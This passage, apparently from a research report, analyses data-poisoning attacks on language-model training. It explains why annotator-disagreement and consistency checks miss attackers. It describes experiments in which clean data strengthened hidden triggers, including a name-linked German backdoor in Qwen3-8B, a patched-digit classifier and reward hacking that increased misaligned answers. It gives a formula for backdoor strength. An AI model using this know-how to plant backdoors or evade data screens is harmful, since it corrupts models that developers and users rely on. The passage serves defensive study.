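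Disagreement between annotators is a weak sign of an attack. Suppose honest annotators disagree with the majority on 25 percent of comparisons, and an attacker who rates 200 comparisons reverses 20 of them. The attacker disagrees with the majority about 60 times instead of 50, which gives a z-score of only 1.6. If the 20 reversed comparisons are all on one topic, the attacker disagrees on about 15 of them instead of five, and the z-score for those 20 is 5.2. But an honest annotator with a minority view on that topic could produce the same result.

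Checking whether annotators are consistent is also not enough to identify poisoning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without a settled opinion. They found that the resulting inconsistency leans in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Such a filter could also miss an attacker who follows a fixed plan and answers more consistently than most honest annotators.

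An expert can check whether a preferred answer contains a false statement or insecure code, but cannot determine which of two polite refusals an annotator should have preferred. Where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correct ones automatically. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this leaves no outside preference labels to poison. Attackers can still interfere if untrusted computers generate the answers used in training.

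### Clean data that strengthens poison

The joint guidance also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison if there are few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since models trained on over 20 times as much clean data were just as vulnerable. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made the attack work.

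In one experiment, researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had written for other users. After training on the combined data, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

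For the result to appear, the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data but lack the trigger. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions produced no German. The extra training time did not explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps also produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 percent German.

A likely explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples, so training can link German to either one. It tends to choose the task, and ordinary questions don't involve number lists. Clean lists show that the task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

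L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. The paper uses illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c. With these values, if q is 1, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives a strength of 3 percent, and adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 76 percent. If q is 0, clean data has no effect.

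The researchers found the same pattern in a digit classifier. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier then mistook 9.8 percent of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for 7s. After the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

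Their third example was reward hacking, in which a model games the test that scores its work. Qwen3-8B was trained on such examples with an instruction only to get a passing score. Under the same instruction, 6.7 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. The figure rose to 15.7 percent when the training set was the same size but 80 percent of its examples were clean.

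A company that quarantined a suspect batch and trained a trial model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong. Training on the full dataset with and without the batch would be a better test, if the test questions contained the trigger. Even then, the test could cast suspicion on an honest supplier, because removing the clean lists would also have prevented the German backdoor. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

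Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, and the effect depended on how much poison they used. One model learned the German backdoor without any clean data when there was enough poison, but when there was very little, adding more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor. They suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from different suppliers, but have not tested this. A company that removed these features would need to keep separate source records, because a concentration test requires them.
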